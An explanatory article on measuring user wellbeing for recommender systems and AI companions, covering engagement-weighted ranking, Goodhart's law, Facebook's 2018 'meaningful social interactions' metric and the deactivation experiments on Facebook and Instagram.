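# Measurable signals of user wellbeing for recommender systems and AI companions

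## What recommenders optimize and why wellbeing is hard to measure

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders content for each user of a service, such as posts on Facebook, videos on YouTube or TikTok, and films on Netflix. Most recommenders choose content by predicting engagement, meaning the things users do that the service can log, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and visits. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for something harder to measure. Many critics of these systems care about wellbeing, or how a person's life goes for them, which can diverge from engagement. The makers of AI companions, chatbots that people use for ongoing personal or emotional conversation, face the same problem. They can count messages and return visits far more easily than they can find out whether the conversations helped anyone.

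Early recommenders asked people what they thought. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, GroupLens, a 1990s system for the Usenet discussion forums, had readers rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix relied on star ratings. Getting people to rate everything they read or watched was difficult, so designers turned to behaviour instead. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a deeper reason for relying on behaviour. A company may want happy users or steady revenue, but nobody has a good way to trace either one back to a single decision about what to show someone, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post.

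### How a feed is ranked

Ranking begins with a rough cut, which reduces everything available to a few hundred candidate items. On X, formerly Twitter, the candidates come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a model that searches the rest of the site. A second model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to react in each of several ways, going mostly by what similar users did with similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

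score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Recommenders put the items with the highest scores at the top. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a version of the scoring formula from leaked TikTok documents, with terms for likes, comments, plays and expected playing time. Real formulas have hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

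X is unusual in publishing its weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a like was worth 0.5 points, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, a reply about 5 and a copied link about 20. The table applies three of those weights to invented predictions for three posts. The predictions and scores are per 1,000 showings.

| Post | Likes | Replies | Copied links | Score |
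|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political jab | 10 | 16 | 1 | 5 + 80 + 20 = 105 |
| Guide to fixing a tap | 20 | 2 | 3 | 10 + 10 + 60 = 80 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 40 | 4 | 0 | 20 + 20 + 0 = 40 |

The jab ranks first despite having the fewest likes. Ranking by likes alone would reverse the order, even with the same posts, user and predictions. Weights can also be negative. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an analyst's reading of X's code by Mick, put a predicted "not interested" at −43.2 points in August. Two of those per 1,000 showings would cut the jab's score to about 19 and drop it to last place. Mick later put "not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708, so any published set of weights quickly becomes outdated.

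Staff usually choose the weights by hand, drawing on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, as Milli and colleagues describe. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current ranking or a changed one and compares how the two groups behave. Pinterest, for example, used such tests for *PinEqualizer* (2026), a system for giving little-seen content more exposure, to check how much a change reduced overall engagement before deciding whether to launch it.

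These tests typically run for one or two weeks, which is short enough to mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, those users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years, they were less active than the comparison group. A decision based on the early figures would have been to remove the penalties. Platforms keep some comparison groups for six to twelve months, but finding the best value for every weight that way would take far more long experiments than they can run. Over the long run, they mostly track retention, or whether users come back, which measures the service's success but may not reflect users' wellbeing.

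### Feelings, judgements and symptoms

Measuring wellbeing directly means asking people, and their answers depend a good deal on the period the question covers. Momentary feeling is how someone feels right now. Researchers usually measure it by experience sampling, prompting people several times a day to report their mood and what they have just been doing. Life evaluation is a judgement of life overall. Researchers typically ask people how satisfied they are with their lives "nowadays", on a scale from 0 to 10, and let them decide how far back that reaches.

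Symptom scales cover a fixed period. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, people rate how often nine symptoms, such as having little interest or pleasure in doing things, have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. According to the Swedish trial report *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms, and a change of 5 points may count as clinically relevant. The GAD-7 measures anxiety over the same two-week period, with seven items and a maximum score of 21.

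These measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. An app might brighten every evening a little while eating into sleep and friendships, and then momentary reports would improve as symptoms got worse. A miserable half hour of scrolling might show up in experience sampling and nowhere else. (Economists also dispute whether answers on such scales can be averaged at all.)

To compare results across scales, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. If PHQ-9 scores in a group have an SD of 5 points, a change that lowers the average by one point has an effect of 0.2 SD. An effect of 0.05 SD is a quarter of a point, which would move the person in the middle of the group up or down by about two places in a hundred.

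Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, compared with about 400 for an effect of 0.2 SD. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. An average effect of 0.05 SD could also come from a tenth of users changing by half an SD while the rest don't change at all. They also warn against treating null results as proof that platforms don't affect wellbeing, because an experiment on individual viewers cannot detect how a ranking affects publishers and, through them, everyone.

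Self-reports can also be distorted by the demand effect, in which answers shift because participants guess what the researchers expect. Someone paid to stay off Facebook for a month knows they are off it, since quitting has no placebo, and can probably guess why a researcher is asking about their mood. A/B tests inside a platform largely avoid this problem because users rarely know which ranking they have, but the platform then controls the experiment and decides which questions to ask.

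### Goodhart's law and the four routes of gaming

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known rewording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For a wellbeing proxy, gaming is any change that raises the proxy without raising wellbeing. This can happen in four ways, some of which require no bad intent.

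**The algorithm exploits errors in the proxy.** Suppose each item has a true effect on the user's wellbeing, scaled to have an average of 0 and an SD of 1 across items. The proxy equals that effect plus an unrelated component with an SD of 2, such as how startling the thumbnail is. Both are normally distributed. Their variances (squared SDs) add up to 1 + 4 = 5, so the proxy has an SD of about 2.24. If the recommender picks the top 1% of items by proxy score, those items average 2.67 SD above the proxy's mean, or about 6 points. Wellbeing accounts for one fifth of the proxy's variance and therefore one fifth of those 6 points, so the picked items have an average true effect of about +1.2. Picking the top 1% by wellbeing itself would have given +2.67. Using the proxy loses more than half of the possible gain, but users still do better than they would with randomly picked items.

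Now let the startling component correlate with wellbeing at −0.6, because what grips people also tends to upset them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the share of a high proxy score that reflects the goal when the two parts depend on each other:

share = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here *a* is the variance of wellbeing, *b* that of the other component, and *c* their covariance, which is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2. The share is −0.2 / 2.6, or about −0.08. The top 1% now average 4.3 on the proxy and about −0.3 on wellbeing. Choosing items at random would have been better, and choosing more strictly is worse, with the top 0.1% averaging about −0.4 on wellbeing. With these SDs, the share becomes negative once the correlation drops below −0.5. It could not become negative if the other component varied less than wellbeing does. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this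 case a "benign" Goodhart's law.

The −0.6 is an illustration, not an estimate, though some evidence supports the negative sign. Cunningham and colleagues report that many platform staff had found negative correlations between engagement and content quality. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who admitted in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, were less likely to be ones that users called "good for the world". Quality is not the same as wellbeing, however. Two studies also found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, although the ranked feeds in both studies already had quality terms built in.

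In that example, checking ordinary items would at least hint at the problem, since the proxy already correlates slightly negatively with wellbeing. The problem is worse when the proxy's error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values occasionally occur. The proxy can then work well on average but fail among the top-scoring items, which are the ones the recommender selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can backfire even when proxy and goal correlate at 0.9, and that safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't transfer directly to a social feed, but online attention is lopsided. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a TikTok account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one.

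**Creators adapt their content to the ranking system.** Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails. YouTube then switched to watch time. The X weights above were publicized in an article advising people what to post. According to Mick's reading, X has since begun to label posts designed to attract replies and may remove their reply points, though Mick could not confirm that this was live.

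It is not obvious how much such adaptation hurts users. Milli and colleagues model two producers competing for one user's attention. If neither producer manipulates, the best weight for a reaction is proportional to how well it distinguishes the item the user values more, divided by the variance of the recommender's predictions of that reaction. An informative reaction that is hard to predict can therefore deserve less weight than a common, less informative one. When the producers do manipulate, they put in equal effort, so their efforts cancel out and the user loses nothing. This result assumes that manipulation doesn't change an item's value to the user. In practice, creators do change what they make, and European political parties told researchers that Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" metric had pushed them into more negative messages.

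**The company picks or drops measures.** Staff at several platforms told the workshop that they had tried different survey wordings until they found questions that agreed with their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. This is partly sound practice, since a new question should agree with what people already know. But a question chosen for that agreement adds little independent evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that companies can use an innocuous survey question to justify a more controversial intervention. A company can also quietly drop a measure that has started to move the wrong way.

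**Users' survey answers can change with the wording of the question or the mix of respondents, even when their lives do not.** "Worth your time" is so easy to satisfy that most people answer 4 or 5 out of 5, which is why YouTube once offered a scale running from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". If the unhappiest users leave or stop answering surveys, average satisfaction rises even though nobody is better off.

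A signal that correlates with wellbeing across a sample of users or posts may not track it when the feed changes. The more important test is an experiment that changes or removes the feed and checks whether the signal and wellbeing move together. Speed and cost also matter, because a ranking system chooses what to show in an instant. A click arrives within seconds and is free to collect, while a PHQ-9 score covers the previous two weeks and takes thousands of respondents to show a small effect. Signals also differ in who can manipulate them. A creator can fish for replies but has little control over a questionnaire sent to a random sample of users, though the company that writes the questionnaire does have that control.

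## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which it presented as a way to act on research about wellbeing. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, passed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

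### From research finding to ranking objective

The research divided social media use into passive use (scrolling and reading without interacting) and active use (posting, commenting and messaging). Ginsberg and Burke (2017), two Facebook researchers, argued in *Hard Questions*, a post on the company's website, that people tend to feel worse after a lot of passive use and better after exchanges with people they care about. They cited an experiment in which University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who used it to post and talk to friends. They also cited Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, in which people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support.

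The benefit in the Kraut study was larger with close friends, and broadcasting status updates alone did not produce it. Ginsberg and Burke mention a study from UC San Diego and Yale in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the new ranking in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends, and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would gain reach. Pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and political parties, would lose reach, especially if people rarely commented on their posts. But his examples of posts that would do well also included news articles that prompted a lot of discussion, and live videos, which on average drew six times as many interactions as regular ones.

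Facebook also had a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, part of the Wall Street Journal's Facebook Files series of September 2021, that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. This motive is compatible with improving wellbeing, and one employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But because Facebook used the same formula for both purposes, a rise in comments could look like an improvement in wellbeing when it benefited only the business.

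### How much each interaction was worth

According to Metz's October 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write, so the weights partly reflected what keeps people posting. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

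In the first half of 2018, the metric gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, 15 for an event RSVP, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. These were significant if they contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words), and a message or reshare also qualified if it contained a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

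The table applies these weights to two invented posts, each shown to the same number of people. One is a friend's news about a new job, and only friends respond to it. The other is a page's post saying that renters shouldn't vote on local taxes, and only strangers respond to it. The multiplier of 1 for friends is an assumption.

| Interaction | Points each | Friend's new job | Page's provocation |
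|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 → 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 → 100 | 40 → 200 |
| Plain reshares | 5 | 0 → 0 | 30 → 150 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 10 → 300 | 60 → 1,800 |
| Total before multiplier | | 460 | 2,170 |
| Closeness multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | **460** | **651** |

The provocative post scores higher even after losing 70% of its points because they come from strangers. It would still score slightly higher with 39 comments instead of 60. The metric gives a five-word insult as many points as a five-word congratulation.

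The people Facebook surveyed said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But in the weights Metz reports, the type of interaction could change a score thirtyfold, while whether the other person was a friend or a stranger changed it about threefold.

Some other settings were plainly mistakes. Until late 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Ranking scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, so a post Facebook considered harmful could still rank first after Facebook halved its score.

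### How publishers and parties responded

By Facebook's own measures, the launch went fairly well. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in tests from August 2018, the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time spent on the platform fell, as Mark Zuckerberg had said it would, but according to a later internal note cited by Metz, time spent viewing the feed rose. In repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

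In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles on self-care and animals struggled. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the complaint, as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked that November and found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and a contentious story might attract both clicks and abuse under any ranking. Still, a publisher looking at its own traffic figures would have learned that stories with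 more negative comments got more clicks.

Political parties described the same incentive. According to an internal report by Facebook researchers from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

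An outside analysis supports only part of the Polish account. For a Washington Post report, the analytics firm Sotrender examined the public posts of Poland's major parties. It found that negative posts became more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But the opposition Civic Platform had already turned negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Sotrender looked only at official pages, and its founder, Dominik Batorski, noted that much of the fighting happened elsewhere. The unnamed party's estimate may still be accurate, though a party might also prefer to blame Facebook for its own attack ads.

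Two academic studies examine the question without leaked material. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed for *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They fitted a statistical model to the period before the change and used it to forecast the political share of posts had the change not happened. The actual share was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. Politics made up about 18% of posts over the decade, so the first-year rise amounts to two or three percentage points. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose because there were fewer posts about other topics.

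Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook had filtered out the non-political posts, but their data cover what pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. It seems more likely that pages posted fewer recipes and pet photos once these no longer reached people. The four years also included elections, the pandemic and other changes to Facebook, so the first-year figure is more reliable than the last-year figure.

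Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* that American users' engagement with news fell through 2017, rose from around the time of the 2018 change until early 2020, and then dropped sharply. Around both turning points, liberals and conservatives clicked on increasingly different news, and the average quality of that news declined. The timing fits Facebook's ranking updates, but the researchers could not tell whether ranking was the cause.

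People in the Kraut study had commented and sent messages mostly because they knew and liked someone, so the researchers could learn something from counting comments. Once comments increased a post's reach, a page could draw them without any such relationship, and starting an argument was an easy way to do it. Mosseri had foreseen a crude version of this, and said Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But a provocative post about renters draws comments without asking for them, and the correlation between commenting and feeling better gives no reason to expect that these comments help anyone.

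### Points for the next reshare

One part of the formula, which Facebook called "downstream MSI", moved a post up a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

Facebook has not published the calculation, but a simplified version shows why this favours posts that spread. Suppose every reshare puts a post in front of 100 people. If 0.2% of viewers reshare it, each view leads on average to 0.2 more views, then 0.04 more, and so on, for a total of 0.25. If 0.8% reshare it, the total is 4 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + …). In this example, a reshare rate four times as high makes the extra audience sixteen times as large, and every comment from that audience adds to the prediction.

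This mattered more because, as Facebook's researchers wrote, misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The term also had little to do with the original research, since people at the far end of a chain usually don't know the person who started it. Many of the users surveyed in 2017 had put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

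Early tests suggested that reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then Facebook was judging proposed fixes to MSI by their effect on MSI, so any fix that worked by reducing angry comments would lower the metric and look like a loss.

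Facebook did give up one engagement signal, the angry emoji, apparently without loss. Merrill and Oremus report that its weight fell from 5 likes to 4 in 2018, then to 1.5, and to zero in September 2020. Data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement. In the example above, setting the emoji's weight to zero takes only 60 points off the provocation, which still wins by 591 to 460 because most of its points come from comments.

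### Facebook's defence and the leaked record

Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from October 2021, defends the 2018 change as based on research showing that engagement with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing. It concedes that the change made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It mainly argues that one platform's ranking cannot explain polarization, because polarization began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular.

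That is a reasonable reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole. But Peretti and the parties complained more narrowly that the ranking gave them more reach for provoking people, and the memo does not address that. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw News Feed ranking, came closer to addressing it when he told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances, so giving friends priority may well have been a good idea. The problems came mainly from the weight given to comments and reshares, regardless of who made them.

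Most of this history comes from leaked memos, which are the source for the point weights, the survey of 69,000 people, the parties' complaints to Facebook, the downstream tests and the results of the angry-emoji change. Journalists mostly quoted or summarized the memos, usually without the sample sizes and margins of error that a published experiment would include. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 of the files through Gizmodo in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but withheld two parts of the series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. Haugen's documents are also a selection and include many notes by staff whose job was to look for harm. None of the news reports cites an experiment comparing users' wellbeing with and without MSI. The evidence that posts became angrier is fairly good, but nobody outside Facebook can say whether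 users became unhappier as a result.

### Does active use improve wellbeing?

Even without gaming, the metric may have had a weak basis. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey-based studies published since 2017. They counted a result as support for the hypothesis if it went in the predicted direction and passed a low threshold, a correlation of 0.10 in studies that surveyed people once.

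| Predicted association | Results in support |
|---|---|
| Active use with higher wellbeing | 22 of 56 |
| Active use with less depression or negative mood | 0 of 36 |
| Passive use with lower wellbeing | 7 of 46 |
| Passive use with more depression or negative mood | 15 of 34 |

The second row most weakens Facebook's case, which had included improvements in depression. Valkenburg and colleagues also found that researchers did not agree on what active use was. Thirty-six of the 40 studies measured active or passive use in a way no other study did. Equal numbers of questionnaires classed likes and comments, which MSI counted, as active and as passive. In statistical analyses of people's answers, likes and comments were associated about equally with both. The theory is also a little muddled, because active use supposedly helps by attracting support from others, but reading that support is passive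 use.

A larger meta-analysis, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health, wellbeing*, pooled 897 effects from 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most effects were negligible, with correlations below 0.10. Active use correlated with higher wellbeing (0.15), but this explains only about 2% of the differences in wellbeing between people. Active use also correlated with more anxiety (0.12) and, most strongly, with online social support (0.34).

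The larger reviews mostly compare different people, and happier people may simply post more. Godard, in *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation*, a 2025 thesis, followed 495 young adults through 21 short surveys over a week. Active use was associated with feeling more connected on social media, passive use with feeling less connected, and feeling more connected with being in a better mood. These results are closer to Ginsberg and Burke's account than those of the larger reviews are. But the strength of every association varied significantly from person to person, and Godard asked people whether they felt connected, which Facebook could not learn by counting comments.

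## Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram

It is hard to tell from surveys whether Facebook makes people unhappy or unhappy people use Facebook more. In a deactivation experiment, researchers avoid this problem by paying a random share of users to stay off a platform for some weeks, then comparing their wellbeing with that of users who return to it or never leave. Because the choice is random, the groups should not differ in temperament, loneliness or anything else that affects both mood and use of the platform.

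### Four weeks off Facebook in 2018

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that ended just after the US midterm elections of November 2018. The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users with ads that offered $30 for a study of "internet browsing" and did not reveal that it involved leaving Facebook. Each person named the payment they would want to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The 61% who asked for less than $102 entered a draw, and the winners received $102 to deactivate their accounts. The researchers checked profile pages to confirm that the accounts stayed inactive. More than 90% of the winners complied, and fewer than 2% of participants missed the final survey.

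People who left gained about an hour a day, and said they spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. An index of their wellbeing that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 SD, which is 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. Their answers to daily text messages about mood also improved, but not by enough to rule out chance. They also knew less about current events (by 0.19 SD) and held less polarized views on policy (by 0.16 SD).

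The distinction between active and passive use behind Facebook's 2018 ranking change implies that leaving should help scrollers more than people who interact a lot. Allcott and colleagues also tested this in the trial and found little sign of it.

The control group stayed on Facebook, so participants could have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers looked for this demand effect and found none. About 5% of those paid to leave still had inactive accounts nine weeks after the trial, when they were no longer being paid, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers.

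### The 2020 trials

Two of the same economists then joined a much larger project with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports one trial for each platform, both in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott and colleagues (2026) published the final version in a journal in November, with the same main estimates. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics took no pay from it and had the final say over the analysis and text.

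Meta put invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. The main samples contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave the platform for $25 a week and normally spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the trial, and the researchers could weight the sample to match other users only on traits they had measured.

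Giving the control group a week off shortened the comparison to five weeks, but it made the groups more alike. Everyone deactivated and saw themselves as part of a study about leaving. If the controls had stayed on Facebook, people who disliked leaving might have dropped out of only the treatment group, and only that group would have had an obvious reason to report feeling better. The design reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, because people can still tell a long break from a short one. The comparison also leaves out the first week, when any relief or sense of loss may be strongest.

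The survey asked how much of the time during the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a scale from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The researchers reversed the scores for depression and anxiety, averaged the three scores and expressed the result in standard deviations. The final survey opened on 4 November, so even the earliest answers covered four weeks that began a week after the controls had returned. It stayed open until 18 November, so the last answers included two weeks when everyone was allowed back, which probably reduced the measured effect slightly.

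Some people broke their agreement to stay off the platform. On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the deactivation group used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. To estimate the effect of staying away completely, the researchers in effect divided the difference in mood by the difference in use. The divisor for Facebook was 0.871, so the reported gain of 0.060 SD corresponds to a raw difference of about 0.052 SD.

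| Outcome | Facebook gain (SD) | p-value | Instagram gain (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | below 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Happier | 0.064 | below 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.156 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.205 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect. The project had 61 main outcomes, most of them political, so about three would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance even if leaving changed nothing. The researchers therefore also calculated q-values, which estimate the share of false alarms among all results at least as strong as a given one. The q-value was 0.002 for the Facebook index and 0.139 for Instagram, which is above the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance. A reader interested only in mood could reasonably rely on Instagram's uncorrected p-value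 of 0.016, but the evidence for Instagram is still much weaker than the evidence for Facebook.

Both gains are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8 in every 100 people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In a meta-analysis of 419 trials, the average psychological intervention improved wellbeing by 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook had 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram had 15%.

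The effects may be larger in some groups than on average. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and sex. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger users. The researchers had not planned either comparison, and the differences between the four Instagram groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). The Instagram pattern matches a common worry about young women, but it needs a trial designed to test it. Heavier users did not gain significantly more than lighter users on either platform, so these results don't support using minutes of use as a measure of harm.

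### Where the time went

Over a quarter of participants in the Facebook trial and a quarter in the Instagram trial provided usable phone-tracking data. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on its app and showed no clear fall in total app time. That time went to TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter, web browsers and other apps. In the 2018 trial, which relied on self-reported time use, participants said they also used other social media less.

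The 2020 trials therefore compare Facebook and Instagram mostly with other apps, and only slightly with time spent with friends. If every app did the same harm per minute, replacing Instagram with TikTok would show no effect, however large that harm was. A small gain from leaving one platform therefore does not show that social media as a whole has a small effect.

### The same data without the experiment

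Allcott and colleagues also analysed their 2020 data with the two methods that most earlier researchers had used. They compared heavier users of the platforms with lighter users, adjusting for demographic differences, and they tracked whether the same people's mood changed along with their use over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. In the 2018 trial, the correlational approach had made Facebook look far more harmful than the experiment did.

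Correlations between Facebook use and wellbeing can mislead in either direction because people choose how much to scroll. Someone who has just lost a job may spend more time on Facebook, which makes it look harmful, but so may someone with many friends, which makes it look beneficial. Following one person over time removes fixed differences such as temperament, but it doesn't help when a bad week causes both low mood and more scrolling. Because the error can change sign, a company cannot correct for it without an experiment. Surveying millions of users wouldn't help either, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

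### How many people a small effect takes

Suppose two groups of *n* people answer a wellbeing scale whose scores have an SD of 1. The difference between their averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/*n*). To pass the usual significance test 80% of the time, the true effect *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 to clear it in four trials out of five. Solving for *n* gives

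*n* per group = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

| Effect (SD) | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Average psychological intervention | 215 |
| 0.09 | Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 1,900 |
| 0.06 | Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 4,400 |
| 0.041 | Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 9,300 |
| 0.01 | A change one sixth as large as leaving Facebook | 157,000 |

Researchers need fewer participants if they also measure wellbeing at the start. If the first and last answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of participants needed. This helps explain how fewer than 1,700 people were enough in 2018.

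In 2020, each person in the deactivation group could earn $150 for staying away, and each person in the control group could earn $25 for doing so. Everyone could also earn at least $25 for completing the two surveys, so two people, one from each group, could earn a combined total of at least $225. At those rates, a trial able to detect an effect of 0.06 SD would cost about $1 million, and one able to detect 0.01 SD would cost about $35 million.

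### Why pooled trials disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomized trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated effects ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 SD in one with 140. Weighted by precision, they averaged 0.11 SD, almost twice the 2020 figure for Facebook.

Broader reviews have reached conflicting conclusions. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) pooled 91 effects from 32 articles and found a small average benefit. The articles covered 5,544 people who limited or stopped their use. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a meta-analysis of complete breaks, which found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. The breaks lasted from one day to nearly a month, and longer ones worked no better.

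These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The 32 articles had an average of 173 participants. With two equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 SD or larger, seven times the 0.06 SD effect found for Facebook in 2020. Most trials of this size would miss a true effect that small, and those that reached significance would exaggerate it. If positive results are more likely to be published, the pooled average will also be too high. A pooled result that misses significance may still be compatible with a gain of 0.05 SD. The 2020 trials collected final surveys from 31,282 people, more than five times as many as the 32 articles combined, so they deserve more weight than either review on the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram.

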